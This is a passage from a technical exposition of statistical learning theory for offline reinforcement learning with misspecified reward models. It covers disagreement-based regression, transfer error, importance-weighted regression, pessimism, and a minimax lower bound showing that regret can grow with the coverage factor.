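and the right side is at most (1 + Λ)ε_inf at every point. For the table with k cells, P averages the function within each cell. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so Λ = 1, and with unlimited data least squares is within 2ε_inf of r* everywhere. A reward model of this kind needs no new algorithm. The two-function class in the example has no such protection.

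### Disagreement-based regression

In the example, A beats B because a1 makes up 99% of the data. A's squared error on a1 is only 0.0025 lower than B's, but with that much weight the difference slightly outweighs A's much larger error on a2. This advantage is of little use, since even the best function in the class may be off by ε_inf. Amortila and colleagues designed disagreement-based regression (DBR) to ignore such small advantages.

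For two candidates f and g and a threshold τ, a filter keeps a record only if the candidates' predictions differ by at least τ:

W_{f,g}(x, a) = 1 if |f(x, a) − g(x, a)| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The method compares f with g on the records that remain,

L̂(f; g) = (1/n) · Σ W_{f,g}(x_i, a_i) · [(f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)² − (g(x_i, a_i) − r_i)²],

where r_i is the noisy reward in record i. It returns the candidate whose worst comparison is best:

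f̂ = the f in F that minimizes the maximum over g in F of L̂(f; g).

The formula subtracts g's loss because f's raw losses on different sets of records would not be comparable. Each rival g leaves a different set, and some sets are larger or noisier than others.

The recommended threshold is τ = 3ε_inf, or 0.15 in the example. With unlimited data, the comparison of r* + A with r* + B looks like this:

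| Response | Share of data | Squared error of A | Squared error of B | Share × (A − B) | Gap between predictions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.002475 | 0.05 | No |
| a2 | 0.01 | 0.2490 | 0.0025 | +0.002465 | 0.449 | Yes |

Least squares adds both rows and gets −0.00001, which favors A, while DBR drops a1 and gets +0.002465, which favors B. The worst comparison for r* + A is therefore 0.002465. The worst for r* + B is zero, which comes from comparing it with itself, so DBR returns r* + B.

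With a finite dataset, only the records containing a2 matter. B wins whenever their average reward exceeds the true reward by less than 0.2745, the midpoint between the two errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, 20 such records are enough to keep the chance of a larger excess below 5%, by Hoeffding's inequality. A dataset of 2,000 records contains 20 of them on average.

#### Why the filter protects the good function

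Write L(f; g) for the value of L̂(f; g) with unlimited data, and let p be the probability that the filter keeps a response from π_ref when it compares f with f̄. The central lemma in the proof by Amortila and colleagues says that if τ ≥ 2ε_inf, then for every f in F

L(f; f̄) ≥ (τ² − 2τε_inf) · p ≥ 0.

On any response that the filter keeps, f is at least τ away from f̄. Since f̄ is within ε_inf of r*, f is at least τ − ε_inf away from r*. The squared error of f therefore exceeds that of f̄ by at least (τ − ε_inf)² − ε_inf² = τ² − 2τε_inf. This holds at each of these responses separately, so f cannot offset a large error on one by being slightly more accurate than f̄ on others.

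Swapping the two functions changes the sign of L, so L(f̄; g) ≤ 0 for every g, and the maximum over g is zero. DBR selects a function f̂ whose maximum is no larger, so L(f̂; f̄) ≤ 0. For τ = 3ε_inf, the lemma gives L(f̂; f̄) ≥ 3ε_inf² · p, so p must be zero. With unlimited data, f̂ therefore differs from f̄ by less than 3ε_inf, and from r* by less than 4ε_inf, on every response that π_ref can give. The learner does not have to identify f̄, because the maximum over g includes it.

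#### The guarantee with finite data

The lemma allows τ = 2ε_inf, but controlling sampling noise requires a wider margin. With τ = 3ε_inf, f is at least twice as far from r* as f̄ is on every record that the filter keeps. The variance of one record's contribution is therefore at most 12 times its mean, so a nearly tied comparison also has little noise. The corresponding variance bound for least squares has an extra 16ε_inf² term, which remains even in a tie.

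Using this property, Amortila and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

E_ref[1{|f̂ − r*| ≥ 4ε_inf} · ((f̂ − r*)² − ε_inf²)] ≤ S, where S = 160 · log(2|F|/δ)/(3n).

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bound on the squared error under any policy π follows by splitting the responses. Those with errors below 4ε_inf contribute at most 16ε_inf². For the others, the proof splits the squared error into ε_inf² and the excess over ε_inf², and the average excess under π is at most C_inf times its average on the data. Therefore

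E_π[(f̂ − r*)²] ≤ 17ε_inf² + C_inf · S.

The coverage coefficient now multiplies only the estimation term, which more data can reduce. If ε_inf is zero, a small enough threshold gives the usual rate for a well-specified class.

Setting τ = 2ε_inf reduces the constant from 17 to 10, because the split then happens at 3ε_inf, which gives 9 + 1 instead of 16 + 1. However, the estimation term shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Amortila and colleagues do not know the best possible constant, or whether a smaller one requires a slower rate. The constant matters when coverage is good. Least squares guarantees C_inf · ε_inf² with unlimited data, so the DBR bound of 17ε_inf² is an improvement only if C_inf is above 17.

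The constants in the estimation term are also large. In the example with δ = 0.05, C_inf · S is about 23,400/n. The guarantee falls below 0.249, the actual squared error of least squares under the comparator, only at about 113,000 records. DBR usually needs only 2,000 records to choose B.

The theorem also implies that the probability that f̂ is off by 4ε_inf or more on a response from π_ref is at most S/(15ε_inf²), a bound that falls in proportion to 1/n. With least squares, this probability stays at 1% in the example however much data there is. But DBR doesn't bound the largest error of f̂, and Amortila and colleagues note that doing so from a finite sample is impossible in general.

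### From the fitted reward to a policy

The DBR bound limits the error under any policy with bounded density ratios, but a greedy learner still needs data that cover what it chooses.

In the bandit, pessimism removes this requirement. Amortila and colleagues do not state the result, but it follows from their regression theorem in a few lines. Errors below 4ε_inf contribute at most 4ε_inf to the average absolute error under π. Where the error is larger, its square is at most 16/15 times the excess over ε_inf², so Cauchy–Schwarz gives

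E_π|f̂ − r*| ≤ 4ε_inf + s√C(π), where s = √(16S/15).

If the learner chooses the policy that maximizes E_π[f̂] − s√C(π), the argument from the data-norm case gives

regret ≤ 8ε_inf + 2s√C(π_comp).

This single-policy guarantee replaces C_inf with the smaller coefficient C(π_comp). The term 4ε_inf is the same for every policy, so the penalty can omit it without changing which policy is best.

The penalty therefore vanishes as the data grow, whereas the data-norm penalty keeps pulling the learner toward π_ref. This matters in the earlier case where the least-squares fit underrates a2 and even the pessimistic learner loses 0.4. If F also contains r* + B, then with enough data DBR selects it and scores the responses at 0.55 and 0.95, so the learner correctly chooses a2.

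### Offline reinforcement learning over several steps

Amortila and colleagues apply DBR to Markov decision processes, where the functions in F estimate an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. The regression target for a candidate f is its Bellman backup, Tf, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value, according to f, of the best action in the next state. They assume that some function in F is within ε_inf of its own backup everywhere, and that for each function in F, some function in F is within ε_inf of its backup everywhere.

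Their algorithm adds the filter to the minimax method that Chen and Jiang studied. That method looks for a function that predicts its own backup nearly as well as any rival in F can. The learner then acts greedily on the result. With H equal to 1/(1 − discount factor), which measures how far ahead rewards matter, the regret against the optimal policy is with high probability at most of order

H · ε_inf + H · √(C_conc · log(|F|/δ)/n).

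For the method without the filter, the known bound has the same second term, but its first term is H · ε_inf · √C_conc.

All-policy concentrability requires every policy that is greedy for some function in F to visit each state-action pair at most C_conc times as often as the pair appears in the data. The proof needs this condition because it bounds the regret by two averages of the gap between f̂ and its backup, one over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits and one over those that the learned policy visits. Each average is at most of order ε_inf plus an estimation term if the data cover the corresponding policy.

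A tabular method that estimates each state's rewards and transitions separately would also avoid amplification under this condition, but the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states, while the amount the filtered method needs depends on log|F|. The result requires density-ratio coverage, since lower bounds show that amplification can be unavoidable when the data cover only the features of a linear class.

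The theorem requires all-policy coverage, although the bandit argument does not. In the multi-step setting, *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses pessimism to compete with the optimal policy under milder coverage assumptions. Combining that approach with the filter would be a natural way to seek a single-policy theorem. The bandit derivation would not be enough, however, because the value of an action depends on the policy that follows it. Evaluating different policies therefore requires fitting different targets, and F would have to approximate all of them in the sup norm.

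### What the method requires

The learner needs an upper bound on ε_inf to set τ, although Amortila and colleagues also give a version that chooses τ from the data. Computation is a harder problem, because a small change in f or g can make the filter add or drop a record, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable.

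The learner can compare every pair of candidates if the list is short. A thousand reward models, trained on other data, would require about half a million comparisons. A neural network has far too many possible settings for this, and gradient descent gets no useful signal from the filter because the filter's derivative is zero wherever it exists. Amortila and colleagues leave a more efficient procedure and the extension to infinite classes as open problems. Their paper is theoretical and does not settle how often misspecification amplification causes serious trouble in practice.

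A drawback of the sup norm is that a single badly modeled response can make ε_inf large. The proof can leave out responses that π_ref never gives, but not rare ones. Suppose the example has a third response, a3, which π_ref gives once in a million draws, and every function in F misses its reward by 0.9. Then ε_inf is at least 0.9 and the recommended τ is at least 2.7. Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by that much, so the filter drops every record, all candidates tie, and DBR may return any of them.

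Using τ = 0.15 might still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result. If the candidates agree on a3, the filter drops it and DBR chooses between A and B as before.

Suppose F contains only one function, so that the comparison of norms doesn't depend on which function the learner picks. The comparator always gives a2, its coverage coefficient is 100, and data are unlimited. The table shows the comparator error and each norm's bound in three cases.

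| Where the function is wrong | ε_data | ε_inf | Actual comparator error | √C · ε_data | 4ε_inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.05 on every response | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| By 0.5 on a2 only | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| By 0.9 on a3 only | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.009 | 3.6 |

The sup norm gives the better bound when the error is spread evenly, but its bound is vacuous in the other two cases. The third case is the most striking because the comparator never gives a3 and the data-norm bound is close to the true error, which is zero.

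In the second case, the error is concentrated on the comparator's rare responses, and ε_inf is ten times ε_data, which exactly equals √C · ε_data. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √C · ε_data for every learner. DBR does not contradict this bound because ε_inf equals √(2C) · ε_data in their hard instances, so a bound proportional to ε_inf already includes the coverage factor.

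## Measuring reward error where the comparator policy acts

The fitted reward's errors affect regret only on responses that the comparator or the learned policy gives. The sup norm also counts errors on other responses, so its bound was 3.6 for the function that was wrong only on a3. The data norm weights the error on each response by how often π_ref gives that response.

The comparator error ε_comp(f) = E_comp|f − r*| counts only errors on responses the comparator gives. Its value depends on f, for which there are two natural choices. One is f_LS, the function that least squares converges to with unlimited data. The other is the function in F that best fits r* on the comparator's responses.

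### Transfer error

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) fit a function by least squares on the data distribution and measure its error under the comparator policy. They call this the transfer error. The comparator can be any policy, optimal or not.

They study the natural policy gradient, an algorithm for Markov decision processes that improves a policy over T rounds. In each round the learner runs its current policy and fits a linear function to the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. It then raises the probability of actions with a high fitted advantage. Two quantities describe the fit:

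- ε_stat is the amount by which the fitted function's mean squared error on the data exceeds that of the best linear function.
- ε_bias, the transfer error, is the mean squared error of that best linear function under the comparator.

With H = 1/(1 − discount factor), the expected regret of the best of the T policies is at most

optimization term + √(H³ · κ · ε_stat) + H · √ε_bias,

where the optimization term shrinks like 1/√T. The coefficient κ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the mean square of a linear function can grow when the distribution changes from the one that starts the learner's episodes to the comparator's. It multiplies the estimation error only, and no coverage coefficient multiplies the transfer error.

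The reason is easiest to see in the bandit, where H = 1. For a linear class, the triangle inequality gives

E_comp|f̂ − r*| ≤ E_comp|f̂ − f_LS| + E_comp|f_LS − r*|.

The difference f̂ − f_LS is a linear function, so κ limits how much it can grow under the comparator. Its mean square on the data is at most ε_stat, because f_LS is the minimizer over a convex class. The other difference, f_LS − r*, is not linear when r* lies outside the class, so κ does not limit its growth. Agarwal and colleagues leave this term as it is and name it.

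When the function class is not convex, a small change in error can switch the least-squares solution to a very different function. In the earlier class of r* + A and r* + B, f_LS is r* + A when A's error on a2 is 0.499. If that error is 0.501, f_LS is r* + B, and its comparator error is only 0.05. Near such a tie, least squares on a finite dataset can select either function, and the two are far apart on a2 even though their mean squared errors on the data are almost equal.

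### Where the coverage coefficient goes

Agarwal and colleagues also state their result in terms of the ordinary approximation error ε_approx, which is the mean squared error of the best linear function on the data distribution. If D is the largest ratio between the comparator's distribution and the starting distribution, then

ε_bias ≤ H · D · ε_approx.

Substituting this into the regret bound brings the density ratio back. They call the inequality crude because it allows for the worst possible placement of the error.

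The bandit version uses the average ratio C instead of the largest one. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

ε_comp(f_LS) ≤ √C · ε_data.

Error function A reaches this bound exactly, so the transfer error can already include the whole coverage factor. For B, the bound is ten times the transfer error. A bound in terms of transfer error is therefore never worse than one in terms of √C · ε_data, and it is sometimes much better. However, evaluating it requires a value for the transfer error.

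Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons to expect the transfer error to be small. It is zero in some models, such as a table with a separate entry for every state and action, or a linear Markov decision process whose features the learner knows. They also observe that modern machine learning often transfers to new distributions much better than worst-case theory suggests. The second reason is an empirical hope about typical problems, and it is weakest where the learned reward is applied to responses unlike those in its training data.

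When a proof must end with a quantity the learner can control, it usually uses coverage to bound error under the competing policy in terms of error on the data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for preferences between whole trajectories. It subtracts the average reward error under the data distribution from the average under a competing policy, and bounds the difference by the square root of the product of the episode length, a coverage coefficient and the variance of the error on the data. The learner's training loss controls that variance, but nothing in training directly controls the error under the competing policy.

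#### The learned policy's errors with a fixed dataset

The bound of Agarwal and colleagues seems to contain no error under the learned policy. This is possible because their learner collects new data in every round. Let π_t be the policy in round t. The regret of π_t is the comparator's average advantage over π_t, and the learner replaces the true advantage with a fitted one. If it used a single fitted reward f̂ in every round, the average error of this replacement under the comparator would be

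E_comp[r* − f̂] + E_{π_t}[f̂ − r*].

The second average is the learned policy's part of the regret, which reappears because an advantage is measured relative to the current policy. Refitting on responses from π_t limits this term. If the policy starts to favor an overrated response, that response appears more often in the next round's data, and refitting can correct its estimate. An offline learner can't make this correction because its data is fixed.

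In a variant of the algorithm that fits action values instead of advantages, the average error must be small under both the comparator and the current policy. To control both averages, Agarwal and colleagues measure the error under uniformly random actions, because no policy can make an action more than |A| times as likely as the uniform distribution does, where |A| is the number of actions. This puts a factor of |A| in the transfer term, which becomes 2H · √(|A| · ε_bias). The bound is useless for a language model, where every possible text is an action. They note that a bound that depends on the sequence of policies can avoid the factor.

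Offline, the density-ratio penalty can control the learned policy's part, but only half of the gain from a small comparator error survives. If the learner maximizes E_π[f̂] − γ√C(π), where γ bounds the data norm of f̂ − r*, the usual argument gives

regret ≤ ε_comp(f̂) + γ√C(π_comp).

The comparator error replaces one of the two copies of γ√C(π_comp) in the bound. The other copy remains because the learner subtracts the penalty from the comparator's score whether or not f̂ is accurate where the comparator acts. For error function B, the comparator error is only 0.05, but the bound falls from 1 to 0.55 because the remaining copy contributes 0.5.

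### The best function for the comparator

The other candidate is the function in F with the smallest comparator error. Take the same data, with a1 in 99% of records, and a comparator that always gives a2. Let F contain f1, which is exact on a1 and off by 0.5 on a2, and f2, which is off by 0.1 on a1 and exact on a2.

| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on a1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Error on a2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error on the data | 0.0025 | 0.0099 |
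| Comparator error | 0.5 | 0 |

Least squares picks f1 because a1 dominates the data, and more records make this choice more certain. The best comparator error in F is zero, but the transfer error is 0.5. The best comparator error therefore cannot bound the regret of least squares, because if f1 underestimates the reward of a2, the greedy learner can lose 0.4, as in the earlier case.

Finding f2 would not always be enough either, because a function with small comparator error can still overrate other responses. Suppose the true rewards are 0.3 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, and another function assigns them 1 and 0.9. Its comparator error is zero, but a greedy learner that used it would choose a1 and lose 0.6 in reward.

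#### Importance-weighted regression

A learner that knows the comparator can find f2 with the reweighting described earlier for covariate shift. With w_i = π_comp(a_i|x_i) / π_ref(a_i|x_i), it minimizes

(1/n) · Σ w_i · (f(x_i, a_i) − r_i)².

The weights turn an average over the data into an average over the comparator's responses, so the expected value of this loss is

E_comp[(f − r)²] = noise variance + E_comp[(f − r*)²],

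where the noise variance is an average under the comparator too. With unlimited data, the weighted fit therefore finds the function with the smallest mean squared error under the comparator. In the example, that error is 0.25 for f1 and 0 for f2.

Coverage affects only how much data this takes. Suppose rewards and functions lie between 0 and 1. The weighted loss on one record then has a variance of at most E_ref[w²] = C(π_comp) and never exceeds C_inf, the comparator's largest density ratio. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average in terms of its variance and range, applies to every function in a finite class at once. With L = log(2|F|/δ), it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

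E_comp[(f̂_w − r*)²] ≤ smallest over F of E_comp[(f − r*)²] + 2√(2 · C(π_comp) · L/n) + 4 · C_inf · L/(3n),

where f̂_w is the weighted fit. Both terms that contain a coverage coefficient vanish as n grows, and the approximation error has a coefficient of exactly one.

The weighted fit needs few records in this example. If f1 underestimates the reward of a2, the fit selects f2 whenever the average observed reward of a2 is less than 0.25 below its true mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 records of a2 keep the chance of a larger shortfall below 5%, and a dataset of 2,400 records contains that many on average. Disagreement-based regression needs about as many in the similar example above, but it requires a bound on ε_inf, whereas the weighted fit requires knowing the comparator.

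### When the comparator is unknown

A learner that knows the comparator could copy it and have no regret against it. The weighted fit is still useful for estimating how good a known policy is, or as a starting point for improving on it. In theory, the most important comparator is the optimal policy. Its weights depend on which response is best at each prompt, so computing them would require the reward function that the regression is meant to find.

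The learner could instead consider every policy that might be optimal. For a short list, it does not even need a reward model. The weighted average of the observed rewards,

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) · Σ w_i · r_i,

has expected value J(π), where the weights are now those of π. Its variance is at most C(π)/n for rewards between 0 and 1. With M candidate policies, the error of each estimate is of order √(C(π) · log(M/δ)/n), plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Choosing the policy with the best estimate less its error allowance gives a single-policy guarantee with no misspecification at all, because the method uses no class F.

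This works only while log M is small compared with n/C. With m prompts and two responses each, there are 2^m deterministic policies, so log M grows in proportion to m. Prompts to a language model rarely repeat, so m is effectively at least as large as the dataset. The learner then needs a reward class to generalize across prompts, and that class introduces the approximation error.

The lower-bound construction of Lee and colleagues uses this gap. It spreads the misspecification over a number of prompts proportional to n · ε_data², which leaves too few records per prompt to tell which response is better. The logarithm of the number of possible optimal policies grows at the same rate, and the error of the weighted estimates is then at least of order √C · ε_data. The learner may know the prompt distribution, π_ref, F, the set of possible reward functions and the size of the approximation error.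 It lacks only the true reward, and therefore the optimal policy.

Because the learner does not know the optimal policy, another option is to replace that policy's distribution with one the learner can compute. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) does this when deciding which records in an offline pool should receive reward labels. This reintroduces a coverage coefficient, which the paper defines to account for the replacement. The coefficient is finite only if the substitute distribution covers every feature direction that the optimal policy uses. If the whole pool misses one of those directions, no choice of labels can recover it.

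### The worst average over a set of policies

A compromise is to require one function to have a small average error under every policy in a set Π. In the bandit, this gives

ε_Π = smallest over f in F of the largest value, over π in Π, of √E_π[(f − r*)²].

If Π contains only π_ref, ε_Π equals ε_data. If Π contains the comparator, some function in F has error at most ε_Π under the comparator. Enlarging Π never decreases ε_Π, but ε_Π cannot exceed ε_inf even when Π contains every possible policy. It may still stay below ε_inf because it averages over prompts, so a large error on one rare prompt has little effect.

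Which function has the smallest worst-case error depends on the set Π. In the example with f1 and f2, let Π contain every policy that gives a2 with probability at most q. The largest root-mean-square error of f1 is then 0.5√q, for a policy that gives a2 with probability q. The largest for f2 is 0.1, for a policy that always gives a1. When q = 0.01, f1 is better and ε_Π is 0.05, the same as ε_data. Once q exceeds 0.04, f2 is better and ε_Π stays at 0.1.

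Xie and colleagues use this kind of norm for Markov decision processes in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For every policy π in Π, they assume that some function in F nearly satisfies the Bellman equation for π, which relates the value of an action to its immediate reward and the value of what follows. That function's mean squared violation of the equation must be at most ε_F under the state and action distribution of every policy in Π. A separate assumption, that F can approximate the Bellman backup of each of its members, uses the data norm, so one theorem contains approximation errors in two norms.

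#### Pessimism over a set of candidate rewards

Their learner keeps every function whose loss on the data is close to the smallest. It scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it, without subtracting a density-ratio penalty, and chooses the highest-scoring policy. The bandit version shows what each norm contributes. Let f̄ be the function that attains ε_Π, let V be the set of functions the learner keeps, and suppose that Π contains π_ref, the comparator and the learned policy. With unlimited data, the learner keeps every function whose mean squared error on the data is within ε_Π² of the smallest, which guarantees that f̄ is in V.

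The argument has three steps:

1. The true value J(π̂) is at least E_π̂[f̄] − ε_Π, because f̄ has a small error under the learned policy. Since f̄ is in V, this is at least the score of π̂ minus ε_Π.
2. The score of π̂ is at least the score of the comparator, because the learner chose π̂.
3. The comparator's score comes from some function in V. This function has a data norm of at most √2 · ε_Π, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its error under the comparator is at most √(2C(π_comp)) · ε_Π.

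Together they give

regret ≤ (1 + √(2C(π_comp))) · ε_Π.

Step 1 needs a small error under the learned policy. If r* were in F, it would be in V, and the lowest value in V could never exceed the true value. Under misspecification, every function in V may overestimate the same response. Suppose F contains only the fit from the earlier case, which overestimates a2. The learner then chooses a2 and loses 0.3, because V contains no function that would lower the score of a2. The density-ratio penalty avoids this loss because it does not depend on the predictions of functions in F.

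Step 3 reintroduces the coverage coefficient. The assumption provides one function that is accurate under every policy in Π, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the others in V, which only have to be accurate on the data. For example, when F contains f1 and f2 and Π contains all policies, the learner keeps both functions. If the true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, and f1 underrates a2 while f2 overrates a1, then the lowest scores are 0.5 for a1 and 0.4 for a2. The learner therefore chooses a1 and loses 0.4 in reward, even though f2 is within 0.1 of the true reward everywhere.

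The theorem of Xie and colleagues has the same structure. Their proof produces a term 2H · √ε_F without a coverage coefficient, which corresponds to step 1, and a larger term in which √C₂ multiplies both approximation errors. C₂ can be much smaller than a density ratio, because it only has to bound how much the Bellman errors of functions in F grow between the data and the comparator. They also allow part of the comparator's distribution to lie outside the covered region. For that part, the bound depends on how much predictions differ among the functions the learner keeps, so poor coverage does not loosen the bound where those predictions are the same. The learner needs to know ε_F to decide which functions to keep, a requirement they describe as common for such methods.

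#### Learners that collect their own data

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the same kind of norm for online learning, where the learner chooses a policy in each episode and sees the results. They call misspecification globally bounded if the error is small for every state and action, and locally bounded if it is small on average under the distributions that policies produce, even if it is large at particular states and actions.

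Earlier guarantees under local bounds mostly concerned policy-based methods, which estimate each policy's value by running it. The best of these needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³ to reach an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for methods that learn values or a model of the environment. Li and Yang prove that methods of the latter two types can also tolerate locally bounded errors while keeping the better rate. Over K episodes with a local error bound ζ, their total regret is of order

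poly(dH) · (√K + K · ζ),

up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the function class and H is here the length of an episode. They also give a version that does not need to know ζ.

Dividing by the number of episodes K leaves an average regret of order poly(dH) · ζ as K grows. The approximation error still has a multiplier, but that multiplier depends on the function class and the episode length instead of a density ratio. The learner runs the policies it considers promising, so the data come to cover the situations those policies reach. An offline dataset comes from π_ref, whichever policy the learner later prefers.

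## Whether any learner can avoid the coverage factor

The pessimistic learner's regret bound contains √C · ε_data, and more data cannot shrink this term. Importance-weighted regression avoids the factor √C, but only for a learner that already knows the comparator. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can remove the factor in general if the learner's only guarantee about the approximation error is its average size on the data.

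Their theorem applies to a dataset of n records with rewards between 0 and R_max, and to any coverage limit C of at least 2. They construct a prompt distribution, a reference policy, a class F and a set of possible true rewards. The optimal policy has a coverage coefficient of at most C under each of these rewards, and the data-norm error is exactly ε_data. For every learner, at least one of the rewards leads to an expected regret of at least

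(1/48) · (√C · ε_data + R_max · √(C · log₂|F|/n)).

The theorem requires √C · ε_data to be at most about 0.18 · R_max and n to be at least C · log₂|F|. With few responses per prompt, both terms match the pessimistic upper bound up to constants.

A learner here is any rule that turns a dataset into a policy. It may ignore F, be randomized, use unlimited computing time and be given everything except the true reward.

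### The construction

Every prompt has two possible responses, a1 and a2, and π_ref gives a2 with probability 1/C. The prompts form two groups, each with total probability 1/2.

The first group has d prompts, and F can represent the true rewards there. Every function in F scores a1 at R_max/2 and a2 slightly higher or lower, and the sign of the difference can vary by prompt. F contains one function for each of the 2^d sign patterns, so log₂|F| = d. The learner's uncertainty about these signs produces the estimation term.

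The second group has m prompts. At each one, every function in F scores both responses at R_max/2, so F cannot represent which response is better or help the learner choose between them. The true reward of a1 is R_max/2, and that of a2 is higher or lower by a gap g, again with a hidden sign for each prompt.

The best function in F is wrong only on a2 at these m prompts, which make up a fraction 1/(2C) of the data distribution. Its mean squared error is therefore g²/(2C). Setting this equal to ε_data² gives

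g = √(2C) · ε_data.

For example, take C = 100, R_max = 1 and a mean squared approximation error of 0.0001.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Data-norm error | ε_data | 0.01 |
| Gap at the misspecified prompts | g = √(2C) · ε_data | 0.141 |
| True reward of a2 at these prompts | 0.5 ± g | 0.641 or 0.359 |
| Regret from choosing wrongly at all of them | g/2 | 0.071 |
| Regret from choosing at random | g/4 | 0.035 |
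| Lower bound from the proof | g/8 | 0.018 |

The reward in each record is either 0 or 1, so its noise variance is about 0.25. The approximation error adds only 0.0001 to the squared loss.

### Why the signs stay hidden

Lee and colleagues choose m to be about 43 · n · ε_data²/R_max², which gives 43 prompts for a dataset of 10,000 records. Each of these prompts appears in about 116 records on average, but only about 1.2 of those contain a2. The records with a1 carry no information about the sign. A single a2 record indicates the right sign only 64% of the time, and many prompts have no a2 record.

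The proof uses Assouad's lemma, which reduces a learning problem to many separate yes-or-no tests. For the misspecified prompts, the argument has four steps:

1. Each misspecified prompt has probability 1/(2m), and the wrong response there costs g. The regret on this group is therefore g/(2m) times the expected number of wrong choices.
2. Take two possible true rewards that differ only in the sign at one prompt. The datasets they generate differ only in the few records of a2 at that prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two dataset distributions is at most 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is also at most 1/2.
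3. A learner that chooses correctly under one reward is therefore likely to choose wrongly under the other. Its two error probabilities add up to at least 1/2, so they average at least 1/4.
4. Averaged over all sign patterns, the learner is wrong at a quarter or more of the misspecified prompts, and its regret there is at least g/8. Some pattern must be at least as bad as the average.

In terms of the data norm, g/8 equals √C · ε_data/(4√2), or about 0.018 in the example. The coefficient in the theorem is smaller, 1/48, so that one constant covers both terms.

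Lee and colleagues say they did not optimize the constants, and a direct calculation for the example shows that they are somewhat loose. With one response per prompt and random signs, the best strategy is to follow the majority of the observed a2 rewards at each misspecified prompt. This strategy is still wrong about 40% of the time and has regret of about 0.028. The pessimistic upper bound is 2√2 · √C · ε_data, or about 0.28, plus estimation error. The best possible guarantee for this level of error and coverage therefore lies between roughly 0.028 and 0.28, apart from estimation error.

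A larger dataset does not reduce the misspecification term, because m grows with n. With a million records, the construction has 4,300 misspecified prompts, which still average about 1.2 records of a2 each, so the term stays at 0.018. By contrast, if F contains 1,024 functions, the estimation term falls from about 0.007 at 10,000 records to 0.0007 at a million.

Collecting more responses per prompt does not change the bound if the total number of records stays the same. Regression on reward differences can't remove the error, because the error changes the difference between a1 and a2. Stricter coverage conditions do not help either. No policy in the construction has a density ratio above C, so the lower bound holds even if C limits the largest ratio for every policy.

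### The same problems in the sup norm

At the misspecified prompts, every function in F misses the reward of a2 by exactly g. One function in F is exact everywhere else, so

ε_inf = g = √(2C) · ε_data.

The lower bound g/8 therefore also equals ε_inf/8, which contains no coverage factor. Lee and colleagues reconcile their theorem with disagreement-based regression by noting that the amplified data-norm error and the unamplified sup-norm error are equal here up to a constant.

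Lee and colleagues study what a learner can guarantee when the average error over the data is bounded, while Amortila and colleagues assume a bound on the error at every point. A data-norm error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 on every response, or an error of 0.141 on a2 at half of the prompts. A guarantee that assumes only the average bound has to cover both cases, but assuming that ε_inf is at most 0.01 rules out the second.

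This knowledge improves the guarantee. With unlimited data, the pessimistic version of disagreement-based regression has regret of at most 8ε_inf, which is 0.08 when ε_inf is 0.01. The bound based on the data norm is still 0.28.

The lower bound also shows what a learner can achieve if it knows both limits. Suppose ε_data is at most e and ε_inf is at most u. Applying the theorem with a data-norm error equal to the smaller of e and u/√(2C) produces problems that satisfy both limits. As long as this error is small enough for the theorem, every learner has regret on some such problem of at least

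the smaller of √C · e/(4√2) and u/8.

The learner can use whichever pessimistic method has the better guarantee. Apart from estimation error, its regret is then at most

the smaller of 2√2 · √C · e and 8u.

Neither paper states this combined result, but it follows directly from their bounds. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 64 for any coverage. Up to constants, the learner avoids the coverage factor only when its sup-norm limit u is smaller than √C · e. In the example, this threshold is 0.1, ten times the data-norm error e.

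### How far the lower bound reaches

The number of misspecified prompts grows with the dataset, so the theorem does not show that regret persists in a fixed problem with unlimited data. Suppose the number of these prompts stayed at 43 while the dataset grew from 10,000 records to a million. Each prompt would have about 116 records of a2, and the majority of their rewards would have the wrong sign only about once in a thousand cases. A learner that kept a separate average for each prompt and response would eventually find the optimal policy, even though F would be just as misspecified.

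For language models this restriction is fairly mild, because prompts rarely repeat and a larger dataset consists mostly of new ones. The independence of the signs is a stronger assumption, because it means that knowing the better response at one prompt doesn't help predict the better response at any other. Real preferences usually follow patterns across prompts, which a learner could exploit with a richer class. The theorem gives the worst case for a learner with no such patterns to use.

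The coverage limit C is also an upper limit on the optimal policy's coefficient, which varies with the true reward. In the example, if a2 is better at about half of the prompts, as in a typical sign pattern, the coefficient is about 50. If a1 is better at every prompt, the coefficient is about 1.01, and a learner that always chooses a1 has no regret. The theorem therefore does not imply that every problem with a given coverage coefficient is hard.

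The theorem is also new, from a preprint that Lee and colleagues posted in September 2026. They disclose that generative AI helped formulate mathematical claims and supplied critical ingredients of proofs, and they say that at least two authors verified every proof generated this way. The lower bound uses standard tools, and the misspecification part is short enough to check by hand.

### Earlier and narrower lower bounds

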